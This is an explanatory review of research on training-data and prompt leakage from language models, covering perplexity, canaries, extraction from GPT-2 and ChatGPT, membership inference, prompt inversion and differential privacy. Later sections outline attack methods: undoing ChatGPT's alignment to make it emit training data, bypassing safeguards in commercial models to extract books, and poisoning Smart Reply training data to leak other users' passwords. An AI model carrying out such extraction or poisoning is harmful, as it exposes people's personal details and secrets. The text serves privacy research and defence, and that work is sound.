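# Privacy leakage from language models: papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, compared with the USENIX Security extraction attacks

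## How language models leak training data

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Developers train one by adjusting its parameters until it assigns high probability to a large collection of text, and the model can later output parts of that text. Researchers have obtained names, postal addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses by querying models. A model has memorized a piece of training text if someone can recover that text from the model.

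Much of the evidence comes from two computer security conferences. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, published at USENIX Security in 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from OpenAI's publicly released GPT-2. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) measured leaks of personal details from models fine-tuned on sensitive documents.

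### Next-token prediction and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole text:

$$\Pr(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

To generate text, software picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Training raises the probability of the token that follows at each point in the training documents.

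Perplexity condenses the same numbers into one score for a text. The score is low when the text is likely under the model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of a text. The average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities is about 1.386. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, which is 4, the same as for an even choice among four tokens at each step. If further training on this text raises all three probabilities to 0.8, perplexity falls to 1.25.

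Developers compute perplexity on unseen text to judge how good a model is. To an attacker, unusually low perplexity on a sentence suggests that the sentence was in the training data. This is not proof, because a stock phrase that occurs in thousands of e-mails also has low perplexity.

### Memorization without overfitting

The training objective favours memorization. Carlini and colleagues point out that the optimal solution would be a model that stores the right next token for every prefix in the training set. Large models come nowhere near this. They barely overfit, meaning that their error on training data is not much lower than their error on new data. GPT-2 went through its 40 GB of training text about 12 times, yet its loss (the quantity that training minimizes) was only about 10% lower on that text than on test text. For years, many people concluded from this small gap that such models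 would not leak training data.

A language model can leak training data even if it doesn't overfit, because overfitting is measured by average loss. If the typical loss on a million training documents is 3.0, but the model has memorized 100 of them so well that their loss is 0.1, the average drops by only about 0.0003, which nobody would notice. The model could still reveal information about the people named in those 100 documents.

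Some text is also hard to predict without memorizing it. Grammar and common knowledge help a model predict most sentences, but no general pattern would let it predict a stranger's phone number. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2026) cite a series of papers proving that some learning tasks require memorization. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorization in reasoning tasks, cites work that makes a similar argument about "long-tail" data, where many kinds of example are rare.

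For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), researchers trained models of different sizes on datasets of different sizes. The models memorized data until they reached a certain capacity, then began to learn reusable patterns instead of the specifics of single examples. The resulting scaling laws predict that most modern models have too much training data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average example was part of it, though this may still be possible for some examples.

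Not every output that matches training data counts as memorization. A model asked to repeat a sentence will usually do so, whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

### What an attacker can learn

Personally identifiable information (PII) is data that identifies a person. A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or address, can do this by itself, while an indirect identifier, or quasi-identifier, can do so only in combination with others. For example, many people share a gender, birth date or postal code, but Lukas and colleagues cite estimates that the three together uniquely identify between 63% and 87% of the US population.

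Organizations that want to train on private records often scrub them first. Scrubbing software tags names, places and similar items, then deletes them or replaces them with a marker such as [MASK], but it misses some. On clinical records, modern taggers find 97% of names and 80% of care unit numbers, according to figures that Lukas and colleagues cite. Publicly available taggers also miss details that take real understanding of language to spot, such as a description of someone's appearance.

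The next step is usually fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, often private dataset. The owner may then give outsiders black-box access to the model. They can send queries and see the outputs, sometimes with the probability of each possible next token, but they cannot inspect the model's weights (its learned parameters).

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on unscrubbed notes, one of which reads "Maria Keller was admitted to the hospital in May", and a scrubbed copy of the notes has leaked, with the line "[MASK] was admitted to the hospital in May". What an attacker can learn from the model depends on what the attacker already has.

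| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What success reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Access to the model, and nothing else | The name "Maria Keller" occurs somewhere in the hospital's notes |
| PII reconstruction | The masked sentence | The missing name is Maria Keller, so she is the patient from May |
| PII inference | The masked sentence and a list of candidates, such as Maria Keller, Tom Brandt and Aisha Noor | Maria Keller is the person on the list who fits the sentence |
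| Membership inference | The complete sentence, including the name | This sentence was in the training data |

Extraction covers any training text, but PII extraction counts only personally identifiable information (PII). An extracted name comes without its context, but the subject of the dataset can reveal it. If all the notes concern cancer patients, a name alone discloses a diagnosis. PII reconstruction and PII inference tie the person to a particular event. PII inference is the easier task because the attacker only has to rank a list of candidates. Its success rate means little without the length of that list, since a blind guess among 100 names is right 1% of the time.

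Membership inference gives the attacker no new text, and Carlini and colleagues call it the least revealing form of attack. It can still do harm when presence in the dataset is itself secret.

### Differential privacy

Scrubbing is meant to remove sensitive items before training, while differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can change the resulting model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes DP as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Training software usually achieves DP by capping each example's influence on each update and adding random noise, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

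Take a randomized training procedure *M* and two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr(M(D)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D')\in O)+\delta$$

Let *D* contain the note about Maria Keller and *D′* lack it. Let *O* be the set of models that complete a certain prompt with Keller's name. The inequality limits how much the note can raise the probability that training produces such a model. Epsilon (ε) sets the maximum factor by which the probability can rise, and delta (δ) allows a small additional increase. If both were zero, the note could not change that probability.

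An epsilon of 1 permits a factor of about 2.7. An epsilon of 8, the value Lukas and colleagues used, permits a factor of *e*⁸, or about 2,981. Leaving delta aside, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance without the note could have a chance of about 0.3% with it, and a one-in-1,000 outcome could become certain. An epsilon of 8 is in line with practice, though the guarantee sounds weak. Lukas and colleagues compare their setting with Apple's QuickType keyboard, with two daily releases at an epsilon of 8, and with Google models at an equivalent of 8.9.

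The factor is a worst-case limit, and actual leakage can be far lower. The guarantee applies to one record at a time, so a name that appears in many notes is less protected.

### Leaks of training data and leaks of prompts

The IEEE symposium has published work on leakage for about a decade, and not all of it concerns training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) introduced membership inference against machine learning. The attacks used only black-box access to classifiers, which are models that sort records into categories.

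The attacker trains several "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target, and so knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker then trains an attack model on the shadow models' outputs, labelled "in" or "out", to predict whether a record was in a model's training data, and applies it to the target's outputs. On classifiers of retail purchases, each trained on 10,000 records, median accuracy was 94% for models from Google's service and 74% for models from Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it was over 70%.

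Shokri and colleagues limit membership risk to what a model reveals about people in its training set beyond what it reveals about anyone else. They don't count general correlations as leaks. A model may, for example, uncover a correlation between a visible trait and a genetic disposition to a disease. That exposes everyone with the trait, including people whose data the developer never had, and no developer of a useful model can prevent it. In their example of membership risk, a model is associated with a disease, and anyone who can show that a patient's record was used to train it may learn that the patient has the disease.

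Pan, Zhang and colleagues studied a different kind of leak in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, at the 2020 symposium. Language models can convert a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software can process. A hospital might send a contractor embeddings of patients' symptom descriptions, believing that numbers are safer than words. Pan and colleagues tested embeddings from eight models, including GPT-2 and Google's Bert. A standard decoder recovered almost nothing useful, so they tried to recover sensitive fragments instead. They could tell whether a medical description contained a given body-related keyword with an average accuracy of 99.8% if the attacker had similar texts to practise on, and 74.8% if not. The attack therefore recovers only the parts of a text that the attacker thought to look for.

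Five years later, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, recovered prompts almost in full. In collaborative inference, several people pool their hardware to run a model that is too large for any one of them. Each computes some of the model's layers and passes the intermediate numbers, called activations, to the next participant. The attacker is a participant who does the assigned work correctly but keeps a copy of the activations received. The attacker first searches for an input that would produce the same activations, staying close to the embeddings of real tokens. The attacker then chooses actual tokens based on how well they match the recorded activations and how plausible they are as language.

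With four participants and the attacker in the last position, the method recovered 88.4% of tokens from the Skytrax dataset on Llama-65B, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. These figures assume that the attacker has all the model's weights, which is realistic for openly published models. Accuracy was still 85.4% on a fine-tuned model when the attacker lacked the other participants' fine-tuned weights. Adding random noise to the activations lowered accuracy only to 79.5%. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) have since proposed training the shared activations to carry less information about the prompt, and they report up to a 35% reduction in attack success.

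In the work on embeddings and activations, the private information is text that a user sends to a model after training. The user need not appear in the training data, and a model with a perfect privacy guarantee for that data would still leak the prompt. Protecting prompts in transit also does not protect text that the model has already memorized. Both kinds of leak are commonly discussed as language model privacy, but evidence about one cannot be used as evidence about the other.

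When a provider trains on its users' conversations, their prompts become training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) found in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that by September 2025 all the major providers they examined collected data unless users opted out.

The symposium has continued to publish papers on both subjects. Its 2025 proceedings (IEEE, 2025) include the prompt inversion paper, a study of prompt stealing, and an extraction attack on models that write code. At the 2026 symposium, *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), by Ruixuan Liu, David Evans and Li Xiong, covered how to measure the risk of training data being extracted through a model's public interface.

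### Privacy risks other than memorization

Mireshghallah and Li argue that research has focused too much on memorization and too little on more pressing harms. They sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy, published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the type of incident each could help with. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 43.6% with the exposure of users' chats through the provider, for example in a data breach.

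The remaining 8% was split among three topics. Inferring personal attributes, such as where someone lives from an innocuous photo, made up 5.8%. Leaks through AI agents that handle private documents and can send messages made up 2.0%. Using AI search tools to profile a person from scattered public sources made up only 0.2%.

The imbalance is large enough that some sorting errors would not erase it. An AI model did the sorting, and the authors checked samples. It is less clear how much of the imbalance reflects memorization by language models, because the training data category also includes model theft, machine unlearning and differentially private training, and the survey covers other kinds of AI model too. A count of papers also doesn't directly measure how much harm each type of incident causes.

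Mireshghallah and Li consider verbatim leakage from pre-training (the initial training on vast, mostly public text) an overstated threat, because a passage typically has to appear many times before anyone can extract it exactly. They worry more about fine-tuning, because the datasets are smaller, the model passes over them more often, and the text frequently comes from users.

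## Extracting text from released models

### Planted secrets and exposure

To test how many times a text must be repeated before a model memorizes it, researchers can add made-up secrets to the training data and try to recover them from the model. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), published at USENIX Security in 2019, turned this into a standard test and called the planted secrets canaries.

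In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on the result. They then computed the model's perplexity on the same sentence with every possible nine-digit number in it, and sorted the billion versions from lowest to highest. The planted secret's rank in this list determines its exposure:

$$\mathrm{exposure}(s)=\log_2|R|-\log_2\mathrm{rank}(s)$$

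Here *R* is the set of possible secrets. The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 29.9, the highest value possible for nine digits. At rank 1,000, its exposure would have been about 19.9. A secret that the model had not memorized would typically rank near the middle of the list, with an exposure of about 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

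The maximum exposure is log₂ of the number of candidates, so a canary that ranks first among 1,000 candidates has an exposure of only about 10. The same limit applies in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses canaries to study fine-tuning.

High exposure does translate into extraction. Carlini, Liu and colleagues trained many models with a nine-digit secret and wrote a search program to look for it. The program always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (They estimated exposure from a fitted curve, so the values can exceed the true maximum.)

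They also tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an e-mail. They planted random phrases between one and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. They measured no memorization of a phrase planted once. After 10,000 insertions, exposure reached 10, meaning the phrase was about 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase but still far too unlikely to extract. The small news model fully memorized a number that occurred only once in its data. The number of repetitions needed to make text extractable depends on the size of the dataset and the number of passes over it.

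Standard ways to prevent overfitting did not lower exposure, but differential privacy cut it from 31 to between 1.1 and 3.2, even at an epsilon of a billion, which provides practically no privacy guarantee.

A canary test measures how readily a training process memorizes a string of a given format repeated a set number of times. It doesn't reveal what else the model memorized, because researchers can only rank a secret they already know. Real secrets may also differ from random numbers inserted into a dataset. Carlini, Liu and colleagues partly addressed this second problem by using e-mails from the energy company Enron, which already contained social security and credit card numbers. They trained a separate model on each affected employee's e-mails and extracted three of the ten numbers they tested, though they still knew in advance what to look for.

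### Searching GPT-2 for memorized text

For their 2021 USENIX Security paper, Carlini and colleagues searched GPT-2's output for any training text, without a list of secrets to look for. OpenAI had released the model but not its dataset, so the researchers could not tailor the attack to text they had already seen. The dataset came from public web pages, which limited the harm that extraction could do.

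Plenty of memorized text is harmless, such as the spelling of a common word. The authors therefore defined k-eidetic memorization, which takes into account how rare a string is. A string *s* is extractable if some prompt exists for which *s* is the model's most likely continuation. It is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and occurs in at most *k* examples in the training set *X*:

$$|\{x\in X : s\subseteq x\}|\le k$$

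For GPT-2, *k* is the number of web pages in the training data that contain a given string, and memorization is more worrying when *k* is smaller. Repeats on the same page do not raise *k*. One extracted 87-character random string appeared ten times on a single page, so *k* was 1 even though training included the string ten times per pass through the data.

The attack had two steps: generate a lot of text, then guess which parts of it came from the training data. The authors generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens in each of three ways:

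- Starting from nothing, they repeatedly drew the next token from the model's 40 most likely choices. This produced many near-duplicates.
- They raised the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, and lowered it back to normal over the first 20 tokens. The model began in unusual places but could then follow a memorized passage to its end.
- They started each sample with five to ten tokens from a separate collection of web pages.

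A first attempt ranked samples only by GPT-2's perplexity. It found software licences and a streaming site's user guidelines, which occur on many web pages, along with text that wasn't memorized, such as a single phrase repeated over and over.

Comparing GPT-2's likelihood for a string with a second measure of predictability helps separate memorized text from stock phrases. One such measure is the likelihood from a smaller version of GPT-2, which also assigns high likelihood to common phrases but has less capacity to memorize rare ones. Another is how much the compression program zlib can shrink the string. Zlib doesn't use the training data, and it compresses repetitive text well. If GPT-2 assigns a string a high likelihood but zlib can barely compress it, the string is probably memorized.

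The authors tried six scores on each set of samples. For each of the 18 combinations, they inspected 100 of the 1,000 highest-ranked samples. The table shows how many of each 100 contained memorized text.

| Ranking score | Started from nothing | Raised temperature | Started from web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
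| Compared with the medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib compression | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with the same text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |

One author searched the web for each of the 1,800 samples, and OpenAI then checked them against the training data, confirming 604 distinct memorized examples (33.5%). The best combination, zlib with web text, reached 67%. Comparison with the small and medium models was better for finding rare text, yielding 13 and 10 random-looking strings respectively. The zlib score yielded only one, and mostly turned up headlines, licences and forum posts.

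Most of the 604 examples were impersonal, including 109 from news and 79 from log files and error reports. Outside the news, 46 examples named individuals. Contact details appeared in 32 examples, which may overlap with those 46. Half were for businesses and half for private individuals. One sample gave a person's full name, postal address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in just one training document. Some samples could also be extended, in one case to 1,450 lines of source code.

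### Model size and repetition

Carlini and colleagues then looked for canaries that occurred naturally in the training data. They found a web page that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. Each link contained a random six-character code, which a model was unlikely to produce without having memorized it. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the beginning that all the links shared, generated 10,000 continuations with each model, and checked which links appeared.

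The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times. The medium model, with 345 million, reproduced about half of those, and the smallest, with 117 million, reproduced none. When also given the six-character code, the medium model produced four more links, and the smallest produced one, which occurred 359 times. None of the models reproduced the listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer.

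The models shared the same training data and procedure, so this is good evidence that model size affects memorization. The figure of 33 is less general because it comes from one kind of string on one page, and GPT-2 had memorized other strings after far fewer repetitions.

### Recall, targets and public data

The 33.5% rate measures precision, and only among samples the authors had picked out as suspicious. The study has no figure for recall because nobody knew how much GPT-2 had memorized in total, though it was probably far more than 604 passages. A slightly different prompt can miss a memorized passage. None of the 273 examples that began with web text reappeared reliably when the authors reused the same opening, but nearly all did when they supplied everything that came before the memorized part.

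The attack was also untargeted. GPT-2 output contact details for some private individuals, but we cannot infer from this how likely an attacker would be to obtain a particular person's phone number. Measuring that likelihood requires a list of the personal details in the training data, which Lukas and colleagues had for their fine-tuned models.

The extracted data were already public, and anyone could have found them with a search engine. Carlini and colleagues argue that using public information can still violate privacy if it is used outside the setting it was meant for, an idea known as contextual integrity. The person whose contact details they extracted had published them for a software project. A chatbot that gives out the same phone number in answer to an unrelated question uses it outside that setting.

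Two of their other findings support this reply. GPT-2 reproduced some text that had since disappeared from the original web pages, so deleting a page does not delete the copy in the model. It also combined real facts from separate sources. One sample described the 2013 murder of a woman but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. The argument explains why extracting public text can do harm, but the GPT-2 results still don't measure how much a model trained on confidential records would leak.

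### Automatic checking on larger models

The GPT-2 study was limited in how much it could confirm because it relied on searching the web by hand. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) avoided this by starting from known training text. The researchers gave a model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the rest word for word. Text that a model completes this way is called discoverably memorized. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) reports that studies of this kind found many models had discoverably memorized about 1% of their training data, using prompts of about 50 tokens. An outside attacker usually has no training passages to start from, so the test is better suited to a developer auditing a model.

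Nasr, Carlini and colleagues wanted to know why this figure was so much higher than what actual attacks had recovered. They repeated the earlier attack on nine models with public training data and used software to check the output. They counted a passage if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the training data exactly. They extracted between several hundred thousand and several million distinct 50-token sequences per model from a billion tokens of its output.

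For GPT-2, they used 9 TB of web text in place of the unpublished training data and found 165,628 sequences of 50 tokens. The 2021 study used a different unit, and one long passage contains many 50-token sequences, but most of the gap between the counts arose because the 2021 attack had extracted much more training data than anyone could confirm.

This study also gives something close to a recall figure for GPT-Neo, an openly published model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers already had a list of discoverably memorized sequences, and an untargeted attack that generated several hundred billion tokens recovered 35% of them. The attack also found memorized sequences that were not on the list, so the list was incomplete.

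### Commercial chat models

ChatGPT at first appeared to leak much less training data. Its developers had aligned it, meaning they had trained it to hold conversations and refuse some requests. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted the earlier attack to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, only 0.02% of the output tokens belonged to 50-token sequences from their web collection. They then got the model to drop its conversational style, and it output training data about 150 times as often. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

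The passages included code, poems, research abstracts and personal details of dozens of people. The researchers searched 15,000 of the attack's outputs for personal details and checked these against the web collection. They found memorized personal details in 16.9% of the outputs. This rate applies to a model under attack, and ordinary users would see a much lower one.

Another of their tests shows how alignment can mislead an auditor. They took 1,000 long passages that they had already extracted and gave the chat model everything except the last 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related OpenAI model with less conversational training completed 75%. An auditor who ran only the standard test on the chat model would have wrongly concluded that it had memorized very little.

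The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. Their attack was specific to that model. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), presents two attacks that undo alignment and reports extracting thousands of training examples from commercial models. Fine-tuning is one way to undo alignment. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reproduces parts of New York Times articles that researchers recovered from ChatGPT this way. The articles came from the model's original training data, not the fine-tuning data.

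Much of the recent work concerns copyright. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured how much of a book each model reproduced in long, nearly verbatim stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two. They used different settings for each model, so the figures do not give a fair ranking of the models.

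Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 11 copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. Newer models have since replaced the four they tested, and the results may not carry over. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models also recall copyrighted books verbatim.

These experiments show that alignment and filters do not remove memorized text from a commercial model. They provide less evidence about whether personal details can be extracted, because a famous novel exists in many copies and quotations and the researchers knew its opening words, whereas a private person's address may appear on only one or two pages. The same caution applies to high extraction rates on openly published models. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) reached verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2% on Llama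 2 70B, using 500 prompts, but one of the memorized passages they show is from a widely reproduced psalm, beginning "The Lord is my shepherd".

### Models that write code

Source code often contains material that developers did not mean to share, such as passwords, access keys and contact details. In *Codebreaker*, Han, Deng and colleagues presented dynamic extraction attacks on code models at the 2025 IEEE symposium. *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (2025) tested GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, and extracted 54 real e-mail addresses and 314 physical addresses associated with GitHub usernames.

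Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, found that fine-tuning code models made data from their original training harder to extract, whereas the attacks on chat models used fine-tuning to extract such data. The two results are compatible because ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite some of what a model has memorized, while fine-tuning designed to undo alignment removes a barrier to extracting what remains.

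More recent commercial models also memorize code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word.

### Telling memorization from prediction

A model can produce a training passage it hasn't memorized because the words are easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should always run the same attack on comparable text from outside the training data. If the model reproduces both kinds of text equally often, the attack provides no evidence of memorization.

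They tried this with Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. The 32-billion-parameter version correctly produced the next 10 tokens for about 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of similar passages it had never seen. This suggests that about a quarter of the apparent extractions were probably just good predictions.

To judge a single passage, they rank it against *N* comparable passages from outside the training data, known as controls. They give each passage a score based on how likely the model is to produce it, and then compute

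$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

Suppose there are 999 controls and four of them score at least as high as the passage. Then *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the researcher decided in advance to accept a 1% false-alarm rate, the passage counts as memorized. This error rate holds only if the controls are comparable to the passage. A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, because another prompt might make the model produce it.

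Exposure uses the same idea, comparing a planted secret with equivalent secrets that were never in the training data. The new test instead works on natural text, for which good controls are harder to find.

The test also separates memorization from practical extraction. For books and Llama 3.1 70B, it could count a 50-token passage as memorized even if the model's chance of producing it was as low as one in 10²¹, and for some books lower still. Nobody could extract such a passage by sampling. Cooper and colleagues would call text extractable only if it passes the test and an attacker is almost certain to obtain it with a realistic number of queries.

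Many personal details are short, and how strongly an exact match indicates memorization depends on how easily a model could guess the detail. A model is very unlikely to guess a random ten-digit phone number, so an exact match is strong evidence of memorization. A common name in a sentence where many names would fit is much weaker evidence, and the same name may also appear in text unrelated to the person in question.

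## Measuring leaks of personal details from fine-tuned models

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 themselves and used tagging software to list the personal details in the training text. They could then report both recall, the share of the listed details that an attacker finds, and precision, the share of the attacker's finds that are on the list.

### Datasets and models

The study used three collections of real text.

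| Dataset | Contents | Records containing a name | Average repetitions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Facts of cases before the European Court of Human Rights | 24% | about 5 |
| Enron | E-mails by employees of the energy company | 81% | about 12 |
| Yelp-Health | Reviews of dentists, psychologists and other health services | 55% | about 5 |

The number of repetitions varies widely around the averages. In the court cases, at least 90% of names had fewer than three repetitions, while a few had a great many.

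Lukas and colleagues used GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They compared undefended models with models trained on scrubbed text, with differential privacy (DP) at an epsilon of 8, or with both defences. The scrubber replaced 21 kinds of item, including names, dates, organizations and phone numbers, with [MASK]. Most of the results concern people's names.

GPT-2 could already produce some names before fine-tuning, so the researchers tried not to count these as leaks. They generated 13 million tokens with the original model and excluded any detail that appeared in that text. They also excluded masked sentences that the original model completed correctly. These exclusions avoid counting a celebrity's name as a leak, or a name that also appears in a web address in the same e-mail. They can also hide real leaks, for example if a private person shares a famous actor's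 name.

### The three attacks

All three attacks assume that the attacker can see the model's probabilities for the next token.

In the extraction attack, the attacker knows nothing about the individual records. The researchers generated 15,000 passages of 256 tokens from each model with an empty prompt and collected every name the tagger found.

Sampling is an inefficient way to check the risk to one person. As a shortcut, the researchers replaced each name in a model's generated text with that person's name and averaged the probabilities that the model assigned to it. This estimate correlated with how often names leaked, but it missed some names that leaked.

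In the reconstruction attack, the attacker also has a scrubbed copy of a training sentence. Suppose it reads "The nurse told [MASK] that [MASK] had left the ward without her insulin", and the attacker wants the second name.

1. A public model, RoBERTa, fills the other gap with a plausible word, giving "The nurse told Anna that [MASK] had left the ward without her insulin".
2. The attacker gives the fine-tuned model the text before the remaining gap, "The nurse told Anna that", samples 64 continuations, and collects the names in them. Suppose these include Maria Keller, Tom Brandt and Aisha Noor.
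3. The attacker inserts each name into the full sentence and computes the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the result.
4. The attacker keeps the name with the lowest perplexity. If the values are 11 for Keller, 16 for Noor and 19 for Brandt, the guess is Maria Keller.

An earlier method, the TAB attack, simply took the model's continuation of the text before the gap. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its prediction at the gap cannot take the ward or the insulin into account. Scoring the whole sentence does. If *S*₀ is the text before the gap, *C* the candidate and *S*₁ the text after it, the probability of the sentence is

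$$\Pr(S_0\,C\,S_1)=\Pr(S_0)\,\Pr(C\mid S_0)\,\Pr(S_1\mid S_0\,C)$$

The first factor is the same for every candidate, and the TAB attack uses only the second. The third is high if the model has learned to associate the candidate with the words that follow. For example, if the training sentence was about Maria Keller, inserting her name makes "without her insulin" more likely.

The attack's weak point is that it still chooses candidates using only the text before the gap. On the Enron e-mails, it picked the right name about 70% of the time when that name was among the candidates. But its overall success rate on GPT-2-Large was 12.7%, which suggests that the 64 samples included the right name in fewer than one case in five.

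The inference attack avoids this problem because the attacker already has a list of names that includes the right one. The attacker only has to fill any other gaps and rank the names by perplexity.

### Results on the court cases

Lukas and colleagues give the fullest comparison of defences for GPT-2-Large, the version with 774 million parameters, fine-tuned on the court cases.

| Measure | Undefended | DP, epsilon 8 | Scrubbed | DP and scrubbed |
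|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction recall | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction precision | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction accuracy | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference accuracy, 100 candidates (chance is 1%) | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Perplexity on unseen text | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

An attacker who samples more text finds more names but can be less sure of each one. On the undefended model, precision fell from 50% after 500,000 tokens to 30% after 4 million.

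Differential privacy greatly reduced every kind of leak, but an attacker with a list of 500 candidates still picked the right one 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. General clues in the sentence, such as a pronoun, do not seem to explain this, because the attack did no better than chance on the scrubbed model, which was trained on the same sentences without the names.

Both defences made the model worse at predicting text, and DP raised perplexity from 9 to 14. Masking personal details in the undefended model's output also raised it to 14, so by this measure DP reduced prediction quality no more than masking did.

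Differential privacy reduced leakage less for the health reviews, where extraction recall on GPT-2-Large fell only from 13.6% to 6.5%. The figure of about 3% in the paper's abstract therefore does not apply to all three datasets. The smaller drop may be partly because most names in the reviews are first names only, which a model can more easily produce by chance.

Details leaked roughly in proportion to how often they occurred in the training data. Undefended models sometimes leaked details that occurred only once, but the researchers never saw this with DP. The DP models didn't leak long strings such as the phone numbers in the Enron e-mails, except for some equally long e-mail addresses, which often resemble their owners' names.

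### Common misreadings

Lukas and colleagues write in their abstract that their attacks can extract up to 10 times more personal details than existing ones. This figure is for what they call reconstruction, which they define separately from extraction. On Enron e-mails with GPT-2-Medium, the TAB attack reconstructed 0.67% of names and the new attack 7.26%. On the court cases with GPT-2-Large, the rate rose about threefold, from 5.81% to 18.27%.

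The paper also describes larger models as more vulnerable, but not all of its results fit that pattern. On the court cases, reconstruction succeeded for 18.27% of names with GPT-2-Large and 13.11% with GPT-2-XL, which has twice as many parameters. On the other two datasets, success rose with every increase in model size. The main extraction results leave out GPT-2-XL, so they cannot show whether it leaks more than GPT-2-Large.

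Scrubbing may miss some personal details despite the zeros reported for it, because Lukas and colleagues used the same tagging software to remove details from the training text and to count leaks. If the tagger missed an unusual name, the name stayed in the training data, and the tagger would probably miss it again in the model's output. They acknowledge this problem and cite tests in which a tagger found between 77% and 93% of personal details, depending on how it was trained. They conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leaks, and they treat all their measurements as lower bounds.

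The leak rates count only exact matches, so "J. Doe" does not count as a leak of "John Doe". They are averages over many details and do not measure how exposed a particular person is.

### Extracting secrets through Smart Reply

Many people use language models only through products that limit what they can send and receive. In *Combing for Credentials*, Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tested whether secrets can leak through such a product. IEEE (2024) lists the paper in the 2024 symposium proceedings.

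"Combing for Credentials: Active Pattern Extraction from Smart Reply" studies Smart Reply, a feature that suggests three answers to an incoming message. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 100,000 pairs of messages and replies from Reddit, in which they had hidden simulated secrets: passwords, the first parts of e-mail addresses, and logins that combined the two.

The attacker in this test can also add training data, which is realistic if a company trains on its users' messages. The attacker adds five records, each pairing a message such as "Give me all passwords" with a reply that lists invented passwords. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer this request with passwords. When the attacker later sends the same message, some of the passwords in the suggested replies are other users' real ones.

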